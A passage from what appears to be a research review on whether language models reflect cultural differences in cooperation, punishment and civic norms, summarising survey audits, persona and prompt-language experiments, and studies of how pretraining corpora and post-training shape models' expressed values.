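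There is better evidence that training text affects comprehension in general. *No One Fits All* (2026) reports that translating a prompt helps models most when the original is in a language with little training text. Poor comprehension could also affect results in games, because a player who misreads one line of the rules may choose the opposite of what they intend. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the choices correctly, but that check did not test whether the models understood the game.

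Weaker command of a language could make a model look cooperative rather than selfish. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models playing a resource-exchange game traded more in every Indic language tested than in English, and payoffs remained balanced between the players. The extra trade could reflect a greater willingness to deal or less careful bargaining. Data on how speakers of these languages play the same game would make the result more informative.

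Translating the prompt also can't distinguish between societies that share a language, such as those of Riyadh and Muscat, so researchers have to name a place in the prompt to do that.

### Answering as 70,000 real people

Assigning a model a persona and translating its prompt can affect the model differently, so a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the other. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the two on 600 questions asking for advice about other people, in 12 languages. The comparison covered features such as emotional expression and tentativeness, and the size of the effects varied a lot between models.

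The largest test of assigned nationalities is *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, an audit based on the Global Preference Survey. The survey asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries about risk, patience, altruism, trust, returning favours and punishing unfair treatment. For the audit, models answered the same questions as about 70,000 of these people from 74 countries. Each prompt gave a real respondent's age, sex, region, country and self-rated cognitive ability.

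The audit's eight models include GPT-4o mini twice, once answering in local languages and once entirely in English. The other six (three OpenAI models, two Gemini models and DeepSeek V3) all answered in local languages. The researchers used Google Translate for most of the translations.

Three questions measured willingness to punish on a scale from 0 to 10. The first asked how willing the person was to punish someone who treated them unfairly, even if they themselves ended up worse off. The second asked the same about punishing someone who treated another person unfairly. The third asked whether they would take revenge for very unjust treatment.

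The table shows how well the models matched people on each preference. "Positive correlations" is the share of countries in which people with higher scores also tended to get higher scores from the model. "Demographic patterns" covers differences by sex, age and cognitive ability. "Cultural patterns" covers differences between groups of countries, such as more and less individualistic ones. A pattern counts as matching if people and the model both showed a clear difference in the same direction, or if neither showed a clear difference.

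| Preference | Positive correlations | Demographic patterns matched | Cultural patterns matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | 98.7% | 95.8% | 67.5% |
| Patience | 97.3% | 100.0% | 57.5% |
| Willingness to punish | 85.3% | 91.7% | 30.0% |
| Returning favours | 83.3% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Altruism | 92.5% | 70.8% | 60.8% |
| Trust | 50.7% | 66.7% | 48.3% |

The models matched cultural patterns worst for willingness to punish, even though they reproduced nearly all the demographic ones. They seem to predict fairly well which people within a country are more willing to punish, but poorly which countries are. The positive correlations are limited evidence of agreement, since a country counts even if its correlation is barely above zero. The audit describes the overall agreement with individuals as modest.

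A regression shows the same weakness for willingness to punish. The coefficient linking the models' answers to people's answers was 0.082. It fell to 0.013 when the researchers controlled for sex, age and cognitive ability, but rose to 0.104 when they controlled for country instead. Most of the models' success therefore came from demographic patterns. The differences in punishment that the models predicted between countries, if anything, made the predictions worse.

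Agreement was weaker for country averages than for individual answers, although one might expect averages to be easier to predict because individual quirks cancel out. Unreliable survey data can't explain this, because the averages of the two halves were almost perfectly correlated (0.984) when the researchers randomly split each country's respondents in half.

The models also agreed with each other on cultural patterns to some extent, with an average correlation of 0.30. They may share some mistaken stereotypes, as could happen if they learned from similar text. DeepSeek V3, the only Chinese model, did not stand out. Its answers about punishment correlated positively with people's in 86.5% of countries, the same share as GPT-4o's.

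Agreement was better in richer countries with more digital infrastructure, but it was only weakly related to population or the number of internet users. If agreement depended mainly on the amount of text from a country, we would expect the number of internet users to matter more. That number is a crude measure of the amount of text, however, since a country's residents may write little that ends up in a pretraining corpus.

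GPT-4o mini's answers about willingness to punish correlated positively with people's in 98.6% of countries when the prompts were in English, and in 87.8% when they were in the local language. For trust, the figures were 36.5% in English and 83.8% in the local language. Using the respondent's own language therefore doesn't reliably make a persona more accurate. An early programming error discarded some answers of zero in the local-language version and made the model answer again, which complicates the comparison.

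*The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, a study by the original survey's researchers, found that people's answers to the survey questions predict saving, schooling, helping others and several other kinds of behaviour around the world. We can't assume that models' answers also predict their behaviour. The audit contains no punishment game, so it doesn't show whether a model that rates itself 8 out of 10 for revenge would pay to punish anyone.

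The questions are also a poor measure of antisocial punishment, because they ask about people who have behaved unfairly. A person in Boston who strongly wants to punish free riders and a person in Muscat who takes revenge on cooperators could give similar answers.

### Synthetic members of small-scale societies

Researchers can also describe a society in the prompt instead of relying on what the model learned in training. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja did this in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) for six small-scale societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. Their program searched the web for each group's characteristics, selected relevant passages and used a language model to turn them into a cultural profile. GPT-3.5 then played economic games as a member of the group described.

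In the dictator game, the model said yes or no to giving away each share of a day's wage, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In the ultimatum game, it answered yes or no to each share in both roles, as the proposer and as the person who could reject the offer. The researchers repeated each decision 100 times. They used GPT-3.5 without a profile as a stand-in for Western players.

The six synthetic groups made significantly different choices in both games, though none behaved purely selfishly. Those based on the Machiguenga and Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, were more self-interested than the one based on the Aché, who share what they hunt. González Bonorino and colleagues report that this pattern broadly resembles human behaviour where data exist.

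The significance tests show only that the profiles changed the model's choices, not that the choices were accurate. The claimed resemblance to people is qualitative. It is also weaker evidence of cultural learning than it sounds, because the profiles describe each society's economy, customs and values. A model told that a group shares its food equally can offer an equal split without having absorbed anything from that group's culture. Some of the web pages may even have described how members of these groups played the same games.

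The Yanomami case avoids this last problem, because González Bonorino and colleagues knew of no such experiments with them. The synthetic Yanomami players were relatively selfish when dividing the money but often rejected low offers. This is odd, since the paper describes the Yanomami as valuing cooperation and equal distribution. Only an experiment with real Yanomami players could show whether the model or the description is closer to the truth.

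### Knowing a norm and following it

A person can know how people in another society behave without behaving that way themselves. Someone who has read the 2008 study could predict that students in Muscat will sometimes punish generous players, and could imitate those students on request, but wouldn't be any more likely to punish a generous player in their own game.

If a language model can describe or imitate a society's norm when a prompt names that society, it has knowledge of the norm but not necessarily a disposition to follow it. It has that disposition if it follows the norm when the prompt mentions no society.

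Suppose a developer trained one model mostly on text from Oman and another mostly on text from the United States. Both might have learned enough to imitate a student in Muscat, so they could play identically when assigned that persona. If their training text had given them different habits, these would appear when they played without a persona. A model might also have such a habit but be unable to identify where it is common, just as people can follow customs they have never thought about.

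Persona experiments mainly test a model's knowledge. GPT-3.5 used the same weights to play members of six societies, so its choices can't all reveal its own habits. At most, they show that it could work out what each description implied. Poor performance is also hard to interpret. Qwen cooperated less when told to be cooperative, probably because it misread the story, so we can't conclude that it doesn't know what cooperation is.

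The distinction is less sharp for a base model. It continues a text as the likely author would, so its knowledge of different authors directly affects its choices. A prompt in Greek may be enough to suggest a Greek author. Post-training gives a model a more consistent character, which might explain why translation has no consistent cultural effect in the games. But all the language experiments here used post-trained models, so they can't test this explanation.

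A model's default behaviour can also depend on how the prompt presents the decision. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied how models with no assigned nationality divide money. Most preferred equal splits, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. But the preference weakened when the researchers hid the social context of the decision. A single neutral prompt is therefore not enough to establish a model's disposition, and a difference between models would be more convincing if it appeared across several wordings of the same game.

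## What models say about civic norms and the rule of law

Surveys are another way to look for cultural differences in models. Researchers have given models the World Values Survey questions used in the 2008 measure of civic norms, one of the two main national predictors of antisocial punishment in people. If models learn a society's norms from its writing, their answers should vary as people's do.

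The survey studies did not have the models play punishment games, so at most they can show whether models have picked up the attitudes that are associated with antisocial punishment in people.

### Chinese and American models

Haslett and colleagues gave their ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements on topics like care, loyalty and authority, and respondents rate how well each one describes them. The second consists of 19 World Values Survey questions about how justifiable they find actions such as divorce, euthanasia and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. They ran each survey 20 times per model in each language and compared the average answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first survey and 5,200 for the second, roughly half of them Chinese and half American.

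Haslett and colleagues standardised each set of answers, so the comparison ignores how strict a respondent is overall. They then measured whether a model and a person gave relatively high ratings to the same questions. The similarity score works like a correlation, with 1 for the same pattern and −1 for the opposite one.

Both American and Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Chinese people was 0.30 lower on average than to Americans. This gap was about 0.315 for American models and about 0.285 for Chinese ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference. English prompts can't explain the greater similarity to Americans, because Haslett and colleagues compared Chinese people's answers with those the models gave in Chinese.

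The World Values Survey result covers only fifteen of the twenty models. The other five, two Chinese and three American, refused to answer some of the questions in all 20 attempts.

The result from the moral questionnaire is harder to interpret. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so a model that reproduced the Chinese average would have seemed to lean American. The models leaned much further than that, so this problem doesn't explain the whole result, but it probably makes them look more American than they are. On the World Values Survey, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals' answers, so that survey is better evidence.

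Changing the prompt had a larger effect than changing the developer's country, though still a small one. On the World Values Survey, prompting a model in a respondent's language raised its similarity to that respondent by 0.042, and assigning it the respondent's nationality raised similarity by 0.038. Having a developer from the respondent's country raised similarity by only 0.008.

Chinese respondents found benefit fraud more justifiable than Americans did. The models' answers were closer to the Americans', and there was no sign that Chinese models differed from American ones. This question accounts for only about 0.02 of the gap, however. Questions about homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment also contributed.

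The benefit-fraud question alone is not enough to predict a country's behaviour in the punishment game. The human regressions predict more antisocial punishment among people who are more tolerant of benefit fraud. But students in Chengdu, the only Chinese city in the 2008 experiment, did less of it than students in eleven of the other fifteen cities.

The study also covers only two groups of people, so it can't show whether the models' values are specifically American or just closer to American values than to Chinese ones. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) suggests the second. It compares ten models' answers to 63 survey questions in eleven languages with those of people in several countries. The models gave similar answers regardless of their origin, and these were closest to the answers of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a culture in an English prompt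 brought the models' answers closer to that culture's than prompting in its language did, and doing both worked no better.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found a similar pattern in Chinese models using a third survey, Geert Hofstede's study of national cultures, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism. They added up the differences between a model's six scores and each country's. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 were closer to the United States than to China in every version of the prompt, including those in Chinese that assigned a Chinese identity. But OpenAI's GPT-4 was closer to China when the prompt was in English and named no country (a total difference of 128 points, against 192 for the United States), although it wasn't very close to either.

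Luther and Brown reworded the questions to ask what "the average person" feels. The answers may therefore reflect what a model has learned about people in general, and in an English prompt "the average person" could easily suggest an American.

Haslett and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the models lean towards American answers. One is the large share of English on the web. Some Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. And developers generally train assistants to avoid harm, which could explain why the models, like the American respondents, gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others. Researchers can't separate the effect of the corpus (the first reason) from that of post-training (the third) by surveying finished models.

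### The same questions in Chinese and English

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour, seems to contradict these results. The researchers found that both OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, gave more group-minded answers in Chinese than in English. They used GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 and repeated each measure 100 times in each language, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026).

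In some tasks, the models rated statements. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives the example "I respect decisions made by my group". In another task, they chose a pair of circles to represent a person and their family or colleagues. When the prompt was in Chinese, both models chose circles that overlapped more, and they were more likely to explain someone's behaviour by the situation than by personality. When asked to recommend a slogan for an insurance company, GPT tended to recommend one about the customer's family in Chinese and one about the customer's own peace of mind in English.

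Both findings can be true because the researchers made different comparisons. Lu and colleagues compared a model's Chinese answers with its English ones, while Haslett and colleagues compared a model's answers with people's. Suppose Americans average 3 and Chinese people average 6 on a seven-point question about loyalty to the group. A model that answers 3.5 in English and 4 in Chinese has shifted towards the Chinese average, but both answers are closer to the American average. Haslett and colleagues also found a small shift of this kind when they changed the prompt language.

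The two studies partly agree about the effect of the developer's country. ERNIE has a Chinese developer, but its answers changed with the language in the same direction as GPT's, so having a Chinese developer did not make its answers group-minded in both languages.

The language effect may not hold in newer models. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tested eight of these, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Each of their four experiments used 30 to 60 questions, while the original tasks had as few as four questions. They found no overall effect of prompt language or model origin in any experiment. Some models answered differently in Chinese and English, but none did so consistently across tasks.

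Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones, and the replication was not exact. In the experiment about explaining people's behaviour, they also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have hidden a language effect. Dolan reports that a similar instruction had made the original models' English answers closely resemble their Chinese ones.

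Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, also found an inconsistent pattern. They gave eight tasks, some involving drawing or describing pictures, to American and Chinese systems in both English and Chinese. The tasks produced 18 measures for which they knew how East Asians and North Americans compare. Differences between prompt languages matched the human pattern on eight of these, and differences between American and Chinese systems matched it on seven. On many of the others, the difference was the reverse of the human one.

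The language effect did match the human pattern when the task was to explain why an employee kept arriving late, which is close to one of the original tasks. Lu and colleagues may therefore have found a real effect that appears only in certain tasks and models. Similarly, in the games, the same language made one model more cooperative and another less so.

### Tax evasion, fare dodging and bribery

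Group-mindedness is a rather indirect clue to how a model would punish. Attitudes to cheating the public are closer to what Herrmann and colleagues measured. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared these attitudes across many countries in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, using the official wording in each survey language. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. Where people in a country had answered in several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the questionnaires.

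Four of the questions were about claiming benefits without being entitled to them, avoiding a fare on public transport, cheating on taxes and accepting bribes. The first three make up the 2008 measure of civic norms. GPT-4o mini's answers for almost every country were near the bottom of a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). When reversed to match this scale, the national averages in the 2008 study run from about 1.2 to 4.1. The model was therefore stricter than people in most countries, and it reproduced hardly any of the variation between them.

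The prompt language did affect GPT-4o mini's other answers. On political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did. On homosexuality, abortion and similar questions, the model's answers clustered around the values typical of Western countries. Insensitivity to prompt language therefore does not fully explain why the model condemned cheating almost uniformly.

If civic norms affect punishment in models as they may in people, GPT-4o mini should punish free riders and spare generous players in every language. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. The model's attitudes may also differ between languages in a way the survey can't detect, because a model that already answers 1 in Danish can't give a stricter answer in Greek.

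The method also removes some of the variation between countries, because those that share a language get the same score from the model. This affects twelve Spanish-speaking and seven Arabic-speaking countries or territories in the data, but it can't explain why the answers were so similar in different languages. A more serious limitation is that the results come from a single, fairly old model, GPT-4o mini, although Haslett and colleagues' results on benefit fraud point the same way for a larger group of models.

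Vicario and colleagues did not test why the condemnation is so uniform. Post-training is an obvious candidate, because developers don't want an assistant to encourage tax fraud. But the uniformity could also come from the pretraining text. People who tolerate fare dodging in an anonymous survey may rarely defend it in writing, and much of the writing about it could be news reports or official warnings. In that case, a model trained only on text from a country with weak civic norms might still condemn cheating.

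Newer models also seem to capture national differences less well than one might expect. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday situations, such as laughing at a funeral. On average, the predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. For a typical situation, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

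The models spread their ratings of different situations within a society more widely than people did, so they were not simply avoiding extreme answers. Using the local language helped a little. But none of the four models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic, even though people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they predicted for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest match. These default ratings were less distinctively similar to Americans' actual ratings. A model's default answers can therefore be closer to its predictions for Americans than to the answers Americans give.

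These questions cover everyday manners rather than tax evasion, and they test how accurately models describe other people's norms rather than which norms they apply. But the results make it less likely that GPT-4o mini gives uniform answers only because it is an older model.

### When officials and courts may not work

The second predictor of antisocial punishment in people was the rule of law. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models' moral judgements in a language reflect how well institutions work where it is spoken. People who often deal with corrupt officials may come to see a bribe as a reasonable way to get by. If they write about it that way, a model might judge bribery more leniently in their language.

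Powdthavee tested six models in nine languages: Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, the only Chinese model. Each model read short stories in which someone makes a decision, and rated how acceptable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 5. Some stories involved an institution, such as the police or the tax office. For comparison, others were about private matters, such as lying to a friend.

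Powdthavee preregistered two studies, recording the hypotheses and planned tests before collecting the data. In the first, the stories about institutions stated the problem openly. The ratings did not differ more between languages for these stories than for the private ones. They also did not differ significantly more when the languages came from countries with very different institutions. The prompt language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in the ratings.

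For the second study, Powdthavee wrote two versions of each story about an institution. In one story, a police officer falsely accuses a driver of running a red light and asks for cash, and the driver pays. In the first version, the driver knows that challenging such charges rarely works. In the second, some challenges succeed and others fail, and it is unclear how this one would turn out. In a story about tax evasion, officials routinely misuse tax revenue in one version, while in the other some public services work well and others work badly.

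Powdthavee expected the ratings to differ more between languages when the story left open whether the institution had failed. For each story, the measure is the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings, which is zero if the averages are all the same. The table shows the average of this measure across the three stories of each type.

| Decision in the story | Failure stated | Failure left open |
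|---|---|---|
| Paying a bribe | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Protesting against or criticising the government | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Reporting misconduct at work | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Favouring family or friends | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Evading taxes or duties | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In twelve of the fifteen stories, ratings differed more between languages when the failure was left open than when it was stated, but this main preregistered comparison was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). In a secondary preregistered comparison, ratings differed significantly more between languages for the open versions than for the private stories (p = 0.007). For tax evasion, the only one of these decisions also included in the 2008 measure of civic norms, ratings differed slightly more between languages when the failure was stated.

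All these differences are small on a scale from 1 to 5, and part of the increase may come from the translations. GPT-4o translated each open version into each language once, but translated the other stories twice, once directly and once more naturally. Averaging over two translations reduces the effect of odd wording, so the open versions could show larger differences between languages for this reason alone. Another reason for caution is that the private stories in the first study had an average standard deviation of 0.20, higher than the 0.18 for the open versions in the second study.

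### Whether the differences follow the rule of law

Differences between languages support Powdthavee's idea only if they correspond to differences in the quality of institutions. To test this, Powdthavee combined three indices, covering corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, into a measure of institutional distance between each pair of languages. Powdthavee hypothesized that ratings would differ more between languages with a greater institutional distance.

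| Stories | All nine languages | Without Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Failure left open | 0.158 | 0.517 |
| Failure stated | −0.277 | −0.243 |
| Private matters | −0.050 | −0.118 |

The preregistered test, which used all nine languages, found a correlation of 0.158 for the open versions, which was not significant (p = 0.206). Powdthavee then noticed that the pairs involving Chinese did not fit the expected pattern. Danish and Chinese had almost the same ratings despite being the furthest apart institutionally, while Chinese and Hindi had very different ratings despite being close. Without Chinese, the correlation rose to 0.517 and was significant (p = 0.033).

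Powdthavee gives two reasons for treating Chinese as an exception. One is that Haslett and colleagues found that models answer more like Americans even in Chinese. But the researchers tested only Chinese and English, so their results don't show that Chinese is unusual. Models might also answer more like Americans in Hindi or Bengali.

The other reason is that DeepSeek may moderate political content in Chinese. In the first study, it gave the stories about institutions an average rating of 2.36 in Chinese, compared with 2.84 for four American models. In English, the gap was smaller (2.71 against 2.94). The second study also found that DeepSeek was stricter about these stories in Chinese. This is some evidence that a developer's country can matter in combination with the prompt language. However, the stories include protests against the government as well as bribes, so the lower ratings may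 have little to do with civic norms. The lower ratings also go against the original idea, which would predict that a model that had learned from the experience of people with weaker institutions would be more lenient.

Even if both reasons are right, Powdthavee thought of them after seeing the data. With only nine languages, removing the one that fits worst can easily produce a strong correlation, so Powdthavee describes the result without Chinese as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

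One preregistered result about institutional distance was significant: the correlation was higher for the versions that left the failure open than for those that stated it (p = 0.036). This test treats the 36 pairs of languages as independent, but each language appears in eight of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. It also depends largely on the negative correlation for the versions that stated the failure (−0.277), and in the first study the correlation for stories of that kind was positive (0.376). If the correlation can change that much between two similar studies, we can learn little from a value of 0.158 or even 0.517.

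The institutional scores also match the languages only crudely. English gets a single corruption score of 65 out of 100, but countries with very different institutions use it widely. In the survey data that Vicario and colleagues used, more than half of the questionnaires in Nigeria and 86% of those in Kenya were in English.

Even a clearer correlation would not be enough to draw conclusions about antisocial punishment. None of Powdthavee's stories involves revenge or punishing someone generous, so a model prompted in Bengali could excuse a bribe and still punish only free riders.

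### Did post-training hide the differences?

To explain the results, Powdthavee proposes that models learn different things about institutions from text in different languages, but that post-training can suppress the differences. When a story openly describes corruption or tax evasion, the model detects a sensitive topic and gives much the same answer in every language. When the story is less explicit, what the model learned from the training text has more influence on its answer.

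This is an inference from how the answers changed with the prompt. All six models Powdthavee tested had been through post-training, so the studies contain no direct evidence of what the models were like before it. The wording of the stories also fits this explanation poorly, because the open versions still describe a police officer suggesting a payment or a trader under-declaring goods. A model trained to react to signs of corruption should recognise many of these cases.

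There is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve post-training. If a story states that challenging the police rarely works, every reader has the same information. If it leaves this open, readers have to rely on their own assumptions. A Danish reader may assume that the courts would help, while a Bengali reader may assume that they wouldn't. People and base models could both show the same pattern.

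Giving both versions of the stories to a base model and its post-trained counterpart would help distinguish between the two explanations. If post-training suppresses the differences, the base model's ratings should vary between languages even when the story states the institution's failure. If the differences come from the missing information, stating the failure should bring the base model's ratings closer together too.

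## Separating the training corpus from later training

Post-training can hide cultural differences only if pretraining created some. Text from a society could teach a model in several ways how to treat cooperators and free riders, and the lessons wouldn't all be the same.

Some text, such as religious teachings, staff handbooks and advice columns, explicitly tells people to do their share and not to bear grudges. A model could learn from this text what a society approves of. But explicit rules hardly ever tell people to punish generous strangers, so they are an unlikely source of antisocial punishment.

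Stories are a more likely source because they link acts to consequences without stating a rule. For example, a miser ends up alone, or neighbours turn on a man who shows off his generosity. A model trained on many stories about resented benefactors might predict hostility in response to a large gift.

Records of what people did, such as forum arguments, court reports and customer complaints, are the training text most similar to behaviour in a game. If people in one country retaliate more in online arguments, a model has to learn this to predict their replies. But corpora leave out much informal conversation, so many of these records may be missing.

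Models also learn from textbooks and papers about these games. Cook and colleagues found references to game theory and behavioural economics in the written reasoning of recent open models, and they warn that a model may answer like an economics student instead of responding to the incentives in the game. Such a model might play the same way wherever the rest of its training text came from. The literature could even create a false cultural effect. A model might punish generous players when a prompt mentions Muscat because it has learned the 2008 results, not because it learned to do so from Omani text.

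### What developers disclose about their corpora

Few developers publish the share of each language in their training text, and the figures for GPT-3 and Llama 2 are several years old. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) collects what Chinese developers disclose, sometimes from reports on an earlier version of the same model. The table combines its findings with descriptions of two European models, from Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and the Swiss AI Initiative (2026). It also includes the American model OLMo 2, using the description in *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and the token count from Cook and colleagues.

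| Model | Country | Training text, in tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | 18 trillion | Multilingual, with a significant portion in English and Chinese |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 14.8 trillion | English, Chinese and others |
| InternLM 3 | China | 4 trillion | Chinese and English web pages make up 86.46% |
| Yi 1.5 | China | 3.1 trillion | English and Chinese |
| Baichuan 2 | China | 2.6 trillion | Unclear |
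| Ministral 3 8B | France | More than 10 trillion | Multilingual, including official EU languages |
| Apertus 1.5 | Switzerland | 17 trillion | Web documents in over 1,000 languages |
| OLMo 2 | United States | Up to 5 trillion | Mainly English |

None of the entries for the Chinese models gives separate shares for English and Chinese text, so Qwen's corpus, as described, could be mostly English or mostly Chinese. The sources clearly overlap, though, since Common Crawl supplies about 80% of Yi's text and most of InternLM's web pages, and Mistral AI also lists it as a source.

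The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models for which the researchers could find no summary. Those 46 include Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both played in Affonso's games. The tracker gives DeepSeek V4's summary, which describes the pretraining data in categories as broad as publicly available information on the internet, a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's summaries get C+ and D+. Apertus and a few other European projects get the best grades, but Affonso tested none of their models.

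Even a published summary may not help much with this question. The official form covers the languages in the training data, but Mistral AI answered that part in one sentence, without percentages.

Wang and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by testing six Chinese and four Western models on up to 21 languages and language variants. They measured reading comprehension and how well each model predicted a text in another language compared with the same text in English. The two groups' average results were very similar across languages (correlation 0.93), except that the Chinese models were better at Mandarin. The Chinese models did well in French and German but sometimes failed to recognise Kazakh or Uyghur, which minorities in China speak.

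The correlation is consistent with overlapping corpora, though developers could also be aiming for the same international benchmarks. One of the six Chinese models is DeepSeek's version of Meta's Llama, which probably raises the correlation a little. More importantly, two models can be equally good at French without having learned the same norms.

### How later training changes a model's values

Training on example answers, the first step of post-training, can quickly change the values a model expresses. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families and saved copies along the way. They tested the copies with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to rate each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

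The outcome depended on which example answers the model was trained on. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability roughly peaked within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. The pretraining corpus was identical, so the difference came from the example answers.

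The next step, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the model's values much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a standard pair tend to express similar values, so the pairs provide little signal for changing the model's values. When they built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, this step could change the model's values too.

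Training on WildChat can also transfer one developer's choices to other models. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutral answers to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model in the conversations. A Qwen model trained on this data also became more neutral, so a Chinese base model seems to have learned the caution of an American assistant.

Values can even spread through answers that have nothing to do with values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama models to favour the typical survey answers of one of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats or Republicans. They then had these models answer sets of 5,000 questions, including mathematics problems and general knowledge tests, and trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as those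 of the models that supplied the answers. The researchers deliberately gave the original models opposing preferences, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

Many developers train on the output of other models. Mistral AI reports using synthetic text from its own models and from outside suppliers. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But ordinary web pages now contain a lot of text written by chatbots, so a base model trained this way may still be influenced by other developers' models.

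Post-training can also exaggerate an imbalance among the people who write or rate the answers. Liu and colleagues varied the share of example answers that matched one group's views from 0% to 100%. Models generally favoured the majority group's views by more than their share of the examples. For example, if 70% of the examples matched Democrats' answers, the model would tend to give Democrats' answers more than 70% of the time. The effect was smaller on questions the examples did not cover. So if a developer's raters lean slightly towards one society's values, the finished model could lean further. However, Liu and colleagues studied opinions rather than cooperation, and only among American groups.

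### Base models compared with their post-trained versions

Teo provides the most direct evidence on cooperation, using the version of the 2008 game without punishment. Teo ran 360 combinations of settings, half with base Qwen 2.5 models and half with post-trained ones, varying model size, randomness, numerical precision and the wording of the game. Base models contributed less in round one than post-trained ones, and this was the largest effect of any setting on first-round contributions (standardised coefficient −0.120, 95% confidence interval −0.133 to −0.107).

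Teo does not convert this into tokens. Because the settings are standardised and half of the runs used base models, the full gap is twice the coefficient. If contributions are on a scale where 1 means all 20 tokens, as the size of the standard errors suggests, base models gave about 4.8 fewer tokens in round one. The coefficient for the last five rounds, −0.080, would correspond to about 3.2 tokens. These differences are large, given that average contributions without punishment differed by at most 6.6 tokens across the sixteen cities.

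Teo suggests that post-training gives models a general inclination to cooperate. This is plausible, but the base models also received a different prompt from the post-trained models and only had to continue a sentence. Base models of every size contributed about the same whether the game had a fixed end or could continue indefinitely, while the post-trained 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game. The base models may have filled in a plausible number without using the rules.

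All of Teo's models come from one family, so the comparison can't show whether their corpus gave them a Chinese habit of cooperating. The punishment results cover only the six post-trained models, three of which punished generous players, so it is unknown whether the base versions would do the same.

Post-training doesn't push all models in the same direction. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference. In one, a guest in India can either wait for the host to begin eating or start while the food is hot. Post-training made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to side with the personal preference. It made DeepSeek and especially Mistral more likely to side with the custom.

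These shifts didn't follow the developers' countries, since an American and a Chinese model moved one way and a Chinese and a French model the other. Post-training moved Llama towards siding with personal preferences and Mistral away from it, and they ended up as the models that did so most and least often. Post-training can apparently create differences between models as well as hide them. However, the open models were small, with at most about 8 billion weights, and following a dining custom is quite different from punishing a free rider.

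### Tracing moral judgements back to training text

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and search for its sources. Farid and colleagues did this in a study of moral judgements in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They asked 13 open models whether actions were acceptable and had them explain their reasoning.

The models' judgements differed between languages, but the differences did not make them match local opinion. On dilemmas that speakers of each language had also judged, the models agreed with people most in English (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least in Arabic (0.47) and Hindi (0.32). In a Qwen model's explanations, reasoning about consequences was most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was. Farid and colleagues conclude that the prompt's language changes the verdicts more than the principles behind them.

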